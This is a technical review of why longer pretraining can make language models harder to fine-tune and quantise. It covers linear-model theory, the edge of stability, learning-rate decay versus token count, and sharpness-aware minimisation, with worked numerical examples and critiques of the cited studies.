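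Each $u_i$ is the product of one weight from each layer. In the simplest case, the two weights start out equal and very small, and stay equal, so each is $\sqrt{u_i}$. Training with tiny steps then gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = 4u_i(s_i - u_i).$$

While $u_i$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of $4s_i$, so strong features grow much sooner than weak ones. With strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and a starting value of one millionth, the features reach half strength at times 0.95, 1.81, 3.45 and 6.56. When the first feature reaches half strength, the second is only at about 0.002. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) analysed how such networks learn. Springer and colleagues cite *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks* (2019) for the result that the features appear one after another.

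If the network starts from small enough weights, it is a good approximation to treat the first $n$ features as fully learned and the rest as absent. The base loss is then

$$L_n = \sum_{i>n} s_i^2,$$

which falls by $s_n^2$ when the network learns feature $n$. Because the features get weaker, each one improves the base loss by less than the one before.

### The effect of noise in the linear model

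Now add independent noise with variance $g^2$ to every weight in both layers. Writing the noise as $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, the network becomes

$$(W_1 + Z_1)(W_2 + Z_2) = W_1W_2 + Z_1W_2 + W_1Z_2 + Z_1Z_2.$$

The first term on the right is the original network, and the other three are errors. The noise has mean zero and is independent between layers, so the errors don't reinforce or cancel each other on average. The expected loss is therefore the base loss plus the average squared size of each error.

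For any fixed matrix $M$, multiplying by the noise gives an average squared size of $d g^2 \lVert M \rVert^2$, where $\lVert M \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $M$. Each learned feature contributes $(\sqrt{s_i})^2 = s_i$ to this sum in each layer. So $Z_1W_2$ and $W_1Z_2$ each add $d g^2 (s_1 + \dots + s_n)$ to the loss. The product $Z_1Z_2$ has $d^2$ entries with a variance of $d g^4$ each, which adds $d^3g^4$. Altogether,

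$$\tilde L_n = \sum_{i>n} s_i^2 + 2dg^2\sum_{i \le n} s_i + d^3g^4.$$

The last term doesn't depend on how much the network has learned. Learning feature $n$ removes $s_n^2$ from the first sum and adds $2dg^2 s_n$ to the second, so the loss after noise changes by

$$\tilde L_n - \tilde L_{n-1} = (2dg^2 - s_n)\,s_n.$$

The benefit of a feature is proportional to the square of its strength, but the damage it allows is proportional to the strength itself. Strong features therefore do more good than harm, while weak enough features do more harm than good. The inflection point comes just before the first feature with $s_n < 2dg^2$.

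Take $d = 4$, $g^2 = 0.2$ and features of strength 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. Then $2dg^2 = 1.6$ and $d^3g^4 = 2.56$.

| Features learned | Base loss | Damage from noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.25 | 2.56 | 23.81 |
| 1 | 5.25 | 8.96 | 14.21 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 12.16 | 13.41 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 13.76 | 14.01 |
| 4 | 0 | 14.56 | 14.56 |

The base loss keeps falling, but the loss after noise is lowest when the network has learned two features. Learning the third feature lowers the base loss by 1 but increases the damage by 1.6. The loss after noise is lowest at one feature when $g^2 = 0.3$ and at three when $g^2 = 0.1$. When $g^2 = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.4, which is below the weakest feature, so the loss after noise keeps falling.

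The last example shows that Springer and colleagues' theorem holds only when there is enough noise, although they describe catastrophic overtraining in this setting as inevitable. Catastrophic overtraining would be inevitable at any noise level only if the network kept finding weaker features without end. This is plausible for language, where there is always some rarer fact or pattern to learn, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

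The increase in damage depends on having two layers. With a single layer, the noise would add $d^2g^2$ to the loss regardless of what the network had learned. With two, the weights in each layer multiply the noise in the other, and those weights grow as the network learns more features. Real language models have many layers whose effects multiply in a similar way, so they could plausibly have the same weakness.

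### The effect of fine-tuning in the linear model

For fine-tuning, Springer and colleagues give the network a new task with the same features but different strengths, $f_1 > f_2 > \dots > f_d$. A feature that the network has already learned moves from $s_i$ to $f_i$. A feature that it hasn't learned stays at zero, because the growth equation above gives no growth when $u_i = 0$. The loss on the old task after fine-tuning is therefore

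$$\sum_{i \le n}(f_i - s_i)^2 + \sum_{i>n}s_i^2.$$

Their first theorem on fine-tuning shows that fine-tuning damages performance on the old task more with every feature the network learned in pretraining, because each learned feature adds $(f_i - s_i)^2$ to the damage. This term is positive whenever the two tasks need the feature at different strengths.

A reversal needs more than that, because learning the feature also removed $s_n^2$ from the base loss. The net change from learning feature $n$ is

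$$(f_n - s_n)^2 - s_n^2 = f_n(f_n - 2s_n),$$

so the old task gets worse only if the new one needs the feature more than twice as strongly. The second theorem says that if the new task needs every feature beyond a certain point much more strongly than the old one did, learning any of those features makes the fine-tuned network worse at the old task. Its proof asks for a factor of four, which leaves room for the approximations.

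In this model, a reversal happens only when fine-tuning turns a weak feature into a strong one. If the new task doesn't use a feature, fine-tuning erases it, and the old-task loss returns to what it would have been without the feature. This loses the benefit of the extra pretraining but doesn't cause a reversal.

Developers can limit the damage with regularisation, which here means adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained network. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, a learned feature ends up at

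$$\frac{f_i + \lambda s_i}{1 + \lambda},$$

between its old and new strengths. A feature now causes a reversal only if $f_n > (2 + \lambda)s_n$, so a stronger penalty can delay the inflection point. The cost is that the network no longer fully learns the new task. The second theorem also covers this trade-off. (The formal version in the paper's appendix has the inequality for the inflection point the wrong way round, but its proof agrees with the main text.)

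In an example that shows the trade-off, the old features again have strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and a new task needs strengths of 4.5, 3.5, 3 and 2.5.

| Features learned | Old-task loss, no penalty | New-task loss, no penalty | Old-task loss, λ = 2 | New-task loss, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.25 | 47.75 | 21.25 | 47.75 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 27.50 | 5.28 | 27.61 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 15.25 | 1.53 | 16.36 |
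| 3 | 6.75 | 6.25 | 0.97 | 9.14 |
| 4 | 10.50 | 0 | 1.17 | 4.67 |

Without the penalty, the old-task loss is lowest after two features and almost triples by four. With the penalty, it is lowest after three and rises only slightly afterwards, but the fully pretrained network ends with a loss of 4.67 on a task it could have learned perfectly without the penalty.

### How far the linear model applies to real ones

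The new-task loss in the table falls with each feature learned in pretraining, with or without the penalty. This is true whenever the new task needs the features more strongly than the old one, because each one gives fine-tuning another feature to use. The linear model can therefore explain why general ability falls while the target-task score keeps rising, as happened with GSM8K and Python code. But it can't explain a fall in the target-task score, such as the one on AlpacaEval in OLMo-1B.

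Forgetting is also unavoidable in the simplified model, because both tasks use the same inputs but require different outputs, and no network could do both. In real training, the text usually shows whether it is Python or a news story, so a network could in principle learn one without losing the other. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) relaxes the assumption of shared inputs in a three-stage version of the model that gives each task its own distribution of inputs.

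The learning rate used in fine-tuning also matters a great deal in real models, but it has no effect on where the linear network ends up, provided that it is small enough for training to be stable. Rofin and colleagues reproduced the learning rate's effect in a slightly different toy network, whose two layers multiply each of 100 inputs separately. They gave it so few fine-tuning examples that many sets of weights fitted the data perfectly. Training with a low learning rate found solutions close to the pretrained weights, while training with a high one erased many of the features that only the old task needed. Limited fine-tuning data, which Springer and colleagues' theory leaves out, may therefore be an important part of what happens in real models.

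The starting weights also matter. Springer and colleagues assume that both layers start equally small. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, 2026) found four kinds of fine-tuning behaviour, depending on the starting weights, in the same kind of toy network that Rofin and colleagues used. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers helped the network both reuse and refine its old features. The assumptions in Springer and colleagues' theory therefore cover only one case, even among linear networks.

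The linear model also can't predict how many tokens a real model can be trained on before it starts to get worse. That would require knowing the strengths of the features in language, which nobody has measured, and the size of the change a given recipe makes. The theory treats pretraining as a smooth process with infinitely small steps, so it has no learning-rate schedule. It shows that learning weaker features could be enough to make a network more fragile, but not whether that or the falling learning rate is responsible in real pretraining runs.

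## Whether token count or learning-rate decay is responsible

In most public runs, later checkpoints have seen more tokens and also have a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues attribute the fragility of later checkpoints to the extra tokens. Rofin and colleagues attribute it mainly to the falling learning rate, which lets the model settle where small changes to its weights raise the loss more. Developers of small models may have to stop pretraining sooner if the extra tokens are responsible, but if the learning-rate decay is responsible, they can keep adding data and change the schedule instead.

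### Sharpness and the damage from a weight change

Sharpness describes how strongly the loss curves upwards around the current weights. For a single weight, this is the second derivative of the loss. For a whole model, the second derivatives form a large matrix $H$, called the Hessian. The curvature along a direction $\Delta$ is

$$\kappa = \frac{\Delta^\top H \Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}.$$

Researchers use "sharpness" for different summaries of $H$. Some mean its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Others mean its trace, which sums the curvature over all the weights, or $\kappa$ in the direction fine-tuning moves the model.

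Suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta$. If the move is small, the pretraining loss afterwards is approximately

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta,$$

where $g$ is the gradient. Watts and colleagues drop the middle term, because the gradient is usually small after long pretraining. This leaves

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa.$$

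If the weights move a distance of 0.5 and the curvature in that direction is 0.8, the loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.1$. Doubling the curvature doubles the increase to 0.2, while doubling the distance instead quadruples it to 0.4.

If every weight gets independent random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the formula gives an average damage of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$ times the trace of $H$. Springer and colleagues were therefore in effect measuring a rise in average curvature when they found that the same small noise did more damage to models with more pretraining. So both sides agree that later checkpoints are sharper but disagree about the cause.

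Watts and colleagues checked the approximation on models with 60 million parameters, using the actual weight change from each fine-tuning run. It usually overestimated the damage. The estimates were close for models with little pretraining and for low fine-tuning learning rates, but they became increasingly too high as pretraining got longer and learning rates rose. Low curvature is therefore a fairly good sign that a model will forget little, but for heavily overtrained models the approximation gives only a rough upper limit on the damage.

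### The edge of stability

The learning rate affects sharpness because large steps are unstable where the curvature is high. Take a loss with a single weight, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$. Its gradient is $\lambda x$, so one step of gradient descent gives

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\lambda x = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x.$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if $1 - \eta\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\lambda < 2/\eta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on the curvature is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies $x$ by −0.5, so the weight overshoots but still gets closer to the minimum. At a curvature of 25, each step multiplies $x$ by −1.5, so the weight moves further away. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 raises the limit to 200, and a curvature of 25 becomes stable, with each step multiplying $x$ by 0.75.

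When a neural network trains at a constant learning rate $\eta$, the top curvature of the loss tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$. Beyond that point the steps overshoot and push the weights towards flatter regions, so the curvature hovers around this limit. Cohen and colleagues named this behaviour the edge of stability in 2021. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit.

Developers train most language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the corresponding limit:

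$$\lambda_{\max} = \left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \gamma\right)\frac{1 + \beta_1}{1 - \beta_1}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature after Adam's rescaling, $\beta_1$ controls how long past gradients affect Adam's updates, and $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. With the common values $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ gives a limit of about 127,000. Lowering the rate tenfold raises the limit to about 1.27 million.

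Language models seem to follow this pattern. When Kalra and colleagues trained several with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the top curvature fell during warmup, stayed near the limit through the stable phase and rose again during decay.

Calculating the Hessian's top eigenvalue takes too much compute for large models, so sharpness in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was measured as $2/\eta_c$, where $\eta_c$ is the smallest step size that would make the loss rise. After an early drop, this measure kept rising through pretraining and mid-training. The learning rate was falling for nearly all of that time, so the rise is equally compatible with an effect of token count and an effect of learning-rate decay.

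### Sharpness in five open runs

Warmup-stable-decay runs are more informative, because the token count rises for a long time before the learning rate changes. Rofin and colleagues measured sharpness throughout five open pretraining runs, including two of this kind, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B. Instead of computing the Hessian, they added a little random noise to the weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

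$$\text{estimated sharpness} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\epsilon}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\theta+\epsilon}(\cdot \mid x),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the next-token probabilities for the text $x$. They set $\sigma$ to $10^{-5}$ and averaged over ten noise samples. The estimate closely followed the true top eigenvalue in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, which is small enough for that eigenvalue to be computed.

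Sharpness rose during all five runs. In SmolLM3 and Apertus, it stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the decay began.

The flat stretch in SmolLM3 is strong evidence against a simple rule based on tokens per parameter. SmolLM3 was trained on 10 trillion tokens, or about 3,300 per parameter, before its learning rate began to fall. OLMo-1B had been trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter at the checkpoint that did worse after fine-tuning. If the ratio alone made models fragile, SmolLM3 should have become sharper well before its learning-rate decay.

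Forgetting followed a similar pattern. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from each run on Anthropic-HH for 500 steps, using the same fixed learning rates for every checkpoint, and measured the drop in average accuracy on six general benchmarks. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints lost more accuracy, and in SmolLM3 the drop grew sharply just as learning-rate decay began in pretraining.

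They also measured the angle between the main directions of variation in the model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. This angle measures how much fine-tuning has altered the features the model uses. In SmolLM3, it stayed constant across checkpoints until learning-rate decay, then rose sharply.

SmolLM3's training run doesn't fully isolate the effect of decay, because Hugging Face also changed the data when the decay began. The new data probably isn't the main cause, since sharpness stayed flat after an earlier change in the mix at 8 trillion tokens, but only the later change added instruction data. The drop in accuracy is also measured relative to the base model, which decay usually improves, so a bigger drop doesn't necessarily mean a worse fine-tuned model.

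Rofin and colleagues also tried to test the cause. They took a checkpoint from SmolLM3's stable phase and trained it for another 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the last 1,000. If decay were the cause, sharpness should have risen only in the run with decay, but it fell slightly in both runs, following similar curves.

They suggest that the run was too short, or that using different pretraining data disturbed the model. Both are plausible. Their decay covered only about 2 billion tokens, compared with roughly a trillion in the original. Still, this was their only direct intervention on the schedule, and it didn't support their explanation. They acknowledge that the link between decay and sharpness rests on earlier work and correlations, and that they "technically cannot claim causality".

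### How sharpness makes fine-tuning more damaging

Rofin and colleagues compared fine-tuning learning rates at the same training loss and found that higher rates caused more forgetting and changed the models' internal features more.

To find out why, they measured the changes in features and loss partway along each of the first 100 fine-tuning steps. The features changed roughly in proportion to the length of the step, but the loss improved by less and less as the step got longer. Large steps therefore change the model's features more for the same improvement in loss.

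As an invented example, suppose that a step of length $a$ lowers the fine-tuning loss by $4a - a^2$ and changes the features by $a$.

| Step length | Loss reduction per step | Steps for a total reduction of 12 | Total change in features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Quadrupling the step length reaches the same loss in fewer steps, but changes the features almost twice as much.

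Higher curvature has a similar effect, since it makes the improvement tail off sooner. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints at the same learning rate, later checkpoints behaved as if the rate were higher. They overshot more often, and their features changed faster with each step. So a rate that is moderate for an early checkpoint can be too high for a late one.

The effect depends partly on the data. With Tülu 3, a newer set of instruction examples, most of the forgetting happened at the very start of fine-tuning, and scores then stayed fairly steady. Rofin and colleagues also matched the runs on training loss, not on performance on new instructions, so their results don't show how much instruction-following a developer would lose by choosing a lower learning rate.

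### Pretraining without decay

Training models on the same number of tokens with and without decay tests the schedule more directly. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues did this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretraining 1-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens and 8-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. At each size, one model kept a constant learning rate after warmup, and six others used cosine, linear or warmup-stable-decay schedules that ended at either a tenth of the peak rate or zero.

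Each model then went through SFT on the Tülu 3 mixture. Yano and colleagues tried SFT learning rates from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score. They averaged that score with the model's scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. They also ran versions with a mid-training stage and scored these on seven tests after SFT. Finally, they trained additional 1-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens.

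The table's first two result columns compare, in points, the model trained without decay and the best decayed model. The last column is the difference between the best and worst decayed models after SFT.

| Model and training tokens | Before SFT | After SFT | Spread of decayed models after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350 billion | −1.7 | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| 8B, 500 billion | −0.8 | +1.1 | 0.8 |
| 1B, 350 billion, then 150 billion of mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 | 3.8 |
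| 8B, 500 billion, then 225 billion of mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 | 4.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion | −1.5 | +0.7 | 0.6 |
| 1B, 2 trillion, then 500 billion of mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 | 1.2 |

In every setting, the model trained without learning-rate decay performed worse than the best decayed model before SFT but better than all the decayed models afterwards. This resembles catastrophic overtraining, where the better base model becomes the worse fine-tuned one, but here both models had seen the same number of tokens.

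The individual margins are small, and Yano and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. If the tests had their usual numbers of questions, sampling alone gives the three-test average a standard error of about 0.7 points. The lead of 0.3 points is less than half of that, and a lead of 1.1 is suggestive at best.

The consistency across settings is better evidence. If the schedule made no difference, the chance of a given model ranking first out of seven or eight in all six settings would be about 1 in 175,000. This assumes the settings are independent, which they aren't quite, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

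It is less clear that removing decay makes a better assistant. For the 8-billion-parameter model with mid-training, the whole advantage of removing decay comes from GSM8K, where the model without decay scored 54.7% and the decayed model with the best average scored 47.3%. But the decayed model was 5.6 points ahead on AlpacaEval and 6.6 ahead on MMLU. On the six tests other than GSM8K, the model without decay averaged 43.0, slightly below the best decayed model's 43.5.

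Two of the models in that setting had the same constant-rate pretraining and differed only in whether the learning rate fell to zero during mid-training. Before SFT, they scored almost the same on GSM8K, at 52.8% without decay and 53.9% with it. Yano and colleagues then fine-tuned both at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, after which the model without decay scored 54.7% and the other scored 34.5%. The test prompt had eight solved examples before SFT and one afterwards, so comparing the two models is safer than comparing each with its earlier score. Decay seems to have made the model's mathematical ability much easier to damage, although the decayed model did better on AlpacaEval and slightly better on MMLU.

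Yano and colleagues measured sharpness as the trace of the Hessian. In the 1-billion-parameter models, decay raised it to two or three times its level without decay. Sharper models also tended to score lower after SFT, with a correlation of −0.71. With only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

The best learning rates for fine-tuning also fit Rofin and colleagues' explanation. In the first experiment at this size, the model without decay did best at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and all six decayed models did best at $10^{-4}$, as expected if sharper models need smaller steps. The pattern didn't hold after mid-training at 8 billion parameters, where the model without decay did best at a very low rate.

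All the schedules in this study had the same peak learning rate, so the constant schedule spent far more of the run at a high rate. The results show that decay can make a model harder to fine-tune, but a model trained with decay from a higher peak might do just as well after SFT as one trained at a constant rate.

Token count may also matter without any decay. Between 350 billion and 2 trillion tokens, the constant-rate model's score after SFT fell from 43.4 to 38.7 on TruthfulQA and from 35.9 to 34.5 on MMLU. The decayed models' scores on both tests fell too. However, the longer runs used batches four times as large. Their validation loss was also higher (2.625 against 2.431 when comparing the constant-rate models), even though their base benchmark scores were better, which suggests that the training or validation text had changed as well. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect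 of the extra tokens.

### The same dispute over quantisation

Researchers similarly disagree about why longer pretraining makes models harder to quantise. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, by Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, describes an experiment that separates the effects of token count and learning-rate decay better than any of the fine-tuning studies.

In one experiment, a 160-million-parameter model was trained at a constant learning rate, with separate decays starting at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens and another at the end of the full 100-billion-token run. The damage from quantisation rose only slightly during the constant phase, but jumped during each decay to a similar level regardless of how many tokens came before. Training ranged from about 75 to 625 tokens per parameter, so this result doesn't cover the extreme overtraining of OLMo-1B.

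SmolLM3 extends the evidence to a much longer training run. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantised its checkpoints and found that the damage from quantisation rose early, stayed fairly constant until the learning rate began to decay, and then increased sharply.

The curvature of their own model changed in the same way. At a constant learning rate, the top eigenvalue rose briefly while the others stayed low, and the trace was stable. During decay, the trace and all 25 eigenvalues they tracked increased. This matters because the edge of stability limits only the top eigenvalue, while the damage from random noise depends on the trace.

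In Springer and colleagues' linear network, the trace can keep rising after the top eigenvalue levels off. In the earlier example with features of strength 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the top eigenvalue reaches 16 when the network learns the first feature and stays there, while the trace rises from 64 to 96, 112 and 120 as the network learns the other three. A ceiling on the top eigenvalue would therefore not stop a model from becoming more fragile as it learned weaker features. The stable trace in the 160-million-parameter model suggests that this happens slowly, if at all, in a real model trained at a constant learning rate.

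### How the two causes may act together

Learning-rate decay alone doesn't easily explain the results from Springer and colleagues' small models. All of these models finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were more sensitive to noise and fine-tuning. If only the final learning rate mattered, they should all have been about equally sensitive.

The time spent at low rates could account for this. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit on curvature, but curvature takes training steps to rise. Longer cosine runs spend more steps at low rates, so their curvature has more time to rise. Token count would then matter because more tokens lengthen the decay, even if the same tokens would do little harm at a constant high rate.

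Watts and colleagues found evidence for both factors in their 60-million-parameter models. The curvature in the direction of fine-tuning rose with the token budget when they used cosine schedules. With warmup-stable-decay schedules and the budget fixed at 192 billion tokens, models with shorter decays forgot less for the same amount of learning.

The best-supported view for now is that learning-rate decay causes most of the sudden loss of robustness, while token count affects the size of that loss. The long flat stretches in SmolLM3 are hard to explain if token count is the main cause, but the small-model experiments suggest that it matters somewhat. Even Rofin and colleagues conclude only that token count alone doesn't drive the effect.

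Token count may also have an effect of its own in very small models. In Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model, quantisation damage grew slowly with the token count even with a warmup-stable-decay schedule. Springer and colleagues' main experiments used an even smaller model, so their results may exaggerate the importance of token count for models of normal size.

### An experiment that would separate them

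A fine-tuning version of the quantisation experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would pretrain one model with a constant learning rate and data mix, up to at least 3,000 tokens per parameter. They would save checkpoints along the way and make three versions of each: one without decay, one with a decay of fixed length, and one with a decay a tenth as long as the training before it.

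They would then fine-tune every version at a range of learning rates, with several random seeds, and compare the damage to general ability at the same level of performance on the target task. The explanations predict different results as the number of tokens before the decay grows:

| Version | Only the final learning rate matters | Only token count matters | Time at low learning rates matters |
|---|---|---|---|
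| No decay | Damage stays low | Damage grows | Damage stays low |
| Decay of fixed length | Damage is higher but constant | Damage grows, as without decay | Damage is higher but constant |
| Decay in proportion to earlier training | Damage is higher but constant | Damage grows, as without decay | Damage is higher and grows |

If damage grew without decay and decay then added to it, token count and decay would be independent causes. The researchers would need to report the fine-tuned scores as well as the damage.

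Part of this experiment needs no new pretraining. Fine-tuning the checkpoints from SmolLM3's long first stage at a range of learning rates would fill in the first row of the table for a 3-billion-parameter model. The decayed versions would take more compute, and Rofin and colleagues' inconclusive attempt suggests that each decay would need to last much longer than 1,000 steps.

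## Pretraining methods that keep later checkpoints easy to fine-tune

If sharpness makes later checkpoints fragile, keeping the model in flatter regions of the loss might let developers pretrain for longer without losing adaptability. Watts and colleagues tested three ways of doing this: an optimiser designed to find flat regions, a higher peak learning rate, and a shorter learning-rate decay. They did more than 80 pretraining runs, using models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters and 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text, and then about 3,500 fine-tuning runs. The most heavily trained models had seen about 3,200 tokens per parameter, slightly more than OLMo-1B.

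### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Ordinary training lowers the loss at the model's current weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) tries to lower the loss at the worst point within a small distance $\rho$ of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so each training step uses an approximation:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights $\theta$.
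2. Move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $\tilde\theta = \theta + \rho\, g / \lVert g \rVert$.
3. Compute the gradient again at $\tilde\theta$.
4. Go back to $\theta$ and use the second gradient for the update.

Suppose a model could settle in a sharp region with a loss of 3.00 and a curvature of 40, or in a flat one with a loss of 3.02 and a curvature of 4. Ordinary training favors the sharp region because its loss is lower. At a distance of 0.05, the loss is $3.00 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 40 \times 0.05^2 = 3.05$ in the sharp region and 3.025 in the flat one, so SAM favors the flat one. If fine-tuning later moves the weights by 0.2, the loss rises to 3.80 in the sharp region and 3.10 in the flat one.

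Nobody knows during pretraining which way fine-tuning will move the weights, so SAM could flatten the wrong directions. Watts and colleagues checked this in 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code. SAM lowered the curvature in the direction fine-tuning actually took and made it grow more slowly as pretraining got longer. SAM's main drawback is that it computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

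### The learning-forgetting frontier

Losses on a new task and on web text both depend on the fine-tuning settings, so one run is weak evidence about a checkpoint. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint at many learning rates and plotted the two losses against each other. A checkpoint's frontier consists of the runs that no other run from that checkpoint beats on both losses. The numbers below are invented.

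| Fine-tuning learning rate | Checkpoint A, code loss | Checkpoint A, web-text loss | Checkpoint B, code loss | Checkpoint B, web-text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 1.7 | 3.60 | 1.8 | 3.50 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1.5 | 3.95 | 1.7 | 3.55 |
| $3 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1.6 | 4.30 | 1.5 | 3.70 |

At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, checkpoint A learns more than checkpoint B but also forgets more, so neither is clearly better. At a code loss of 1.5, B is better, because its web-text loss is 3.70 and A's is 3.95. A's run at the highest learning rate isn't on A's frontier, because its run at $10^{-3}$ has lower losses on both code and web text.

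### Results for small models

Watts and colleagues compared SAM with AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use. They tuned the pretraining learning rate for AdamW and reused it for SAM, which gave AdamW an advantage. SAM's base models had similar or slightly worse loss but better frontiers on all five fine-tuning datasets. In 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning to the same code loss raised the web-text loss by 0.5 with AdamW and by 0.1 with SAM, which is 80% less forgetting.

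The advantage grew between 12 and 192 billion tokens. It was smallest for the instruction data, Tülu 3, probably because those examples are more similar to the web text. The results are therefore less encouraging for training an assistant than for training on code.

SAM might have helped only by learning more slowly. A SAM model trained on 192 billion tokens would then resemble an AdamW model stopped earlier, which would also forget less. To test this, Watts and colleagues compared models with equal base loss, whatever their token counts. As in their test for reversals, they looked for the least forgetting among the runs that reached a target fine-tuning loss. The target was the lowest loss that every checkpoint $i$ could reach:

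$$\tau = \max_i \; \min_{\text{runs}} L_{\text{new task}}^{(i)}.$$

SAM models forgot less than AdamW models with the same base loss, so slower learning can't be the whole explanation. On code, the AdamW models' reversal began at a base loss of about 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving. Longer training might still produce a reversal in the SAM models, and Watts and colleagues describe SAM as delaying catastrophic overtraining rather than preventing it.

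The two simpler methods, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay, also worked. A peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ gave the lowest base loss, but higher rates, up to the highest tested ($3 \times 10^{-3}$), gave better frontiers on code. With a warmup-stable-decay schedule, a decay over 20% of training gave the lowest base loss, while a decay over 5% gave the best frontier. The 5% decay was the shortest tested, so an even shorter one could be better, which would fit the results for pretraining without decay.

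### A short phase of SAM at 1 billion parameters

Most of the damage seems to come during learning-rate decay, so Watts and colleagues tried using SAM only then. When the decay lasts 10% of training, this adds about 10% to the compute instead of 100%. In the 60-million-parameter model, it gave much of the benefit of using SAM throughout.

Watts and colleagues then took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint that the Allen Institute had trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more, once with AdamW and once with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model averaged 42.9 on ten benchmarks and the AdamW model 43.2. They fine-tuned both to about the same loss on the new data and measured how far the benchmark average fell. It fell 31% less with SAM than with AdamW after training on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, 22% less after training on a second mathematics dataset, and 35% less after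 training on Tülu 3. For the fourth dataset, text about music, they report an improvement in their results section but say in their conclusion that there was none.

The MetaMath result is hard to interpret as pure forgetting because one of the ten benchmarks is GSM8K, and MetaMath includes reworded versions of GSM8K's training questions. The average therefore mixes abilities the model might lose with one that fine-tuning trains.

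Watts and colleagues report that quantising each model's weights to 4 bits caused a 40% smaller loss of benchmark performance with SAM. GSM8K also has the largest influence on this result.

| Model | All ten benchmarks | GSM8K | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, before quantisation | 43.2 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| AdamW, 4-bit | 38.9 | 21.6 | 40.8 |
| SAM, before quantisation | 42.9 | 42.5 | 43.0 |
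| SAM, 4-bit | 40.6 | 35.2 | 41.2 |

The 40% figure measures both drops relative to the AdamW model's score of 43.2, which gives 4.3 points for AdamW and 2.6 for SAM. On the nine benchmarks other than GSM8K, the same calculation gives 2.3 and 1.9, a reduction of only 17%. The difference on GSM8K is far too large to be noise in the test questions, but it reflects the fragility of step-by-step arithmetic more than general ability.

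### Quantisation in larger models

Quantisation is a useful parallel to fine-tuning because testing it on large models takes little compute. In the small models, SAM, higher peak learning rates and shorter decays all reduced the damage from both quantisation and fine-tuning. For a 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, SAM cut the rise in loss from 0.14 to 0.08.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* covers open models with up to 32 billion parameters and adds another remedy, averaging the weights of several checkpoints. The Allen Institute made its three larger OLMo 2 models by averaging models from separate mid-training runs, and each average degraded less under 3-bit quantisation than any of the models that went into it. For a 160-million-parameter model, averaging recent checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate gave a higher loss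 than decaying the learning rate, but after quantisation the averaged model's loss was equal or lower.

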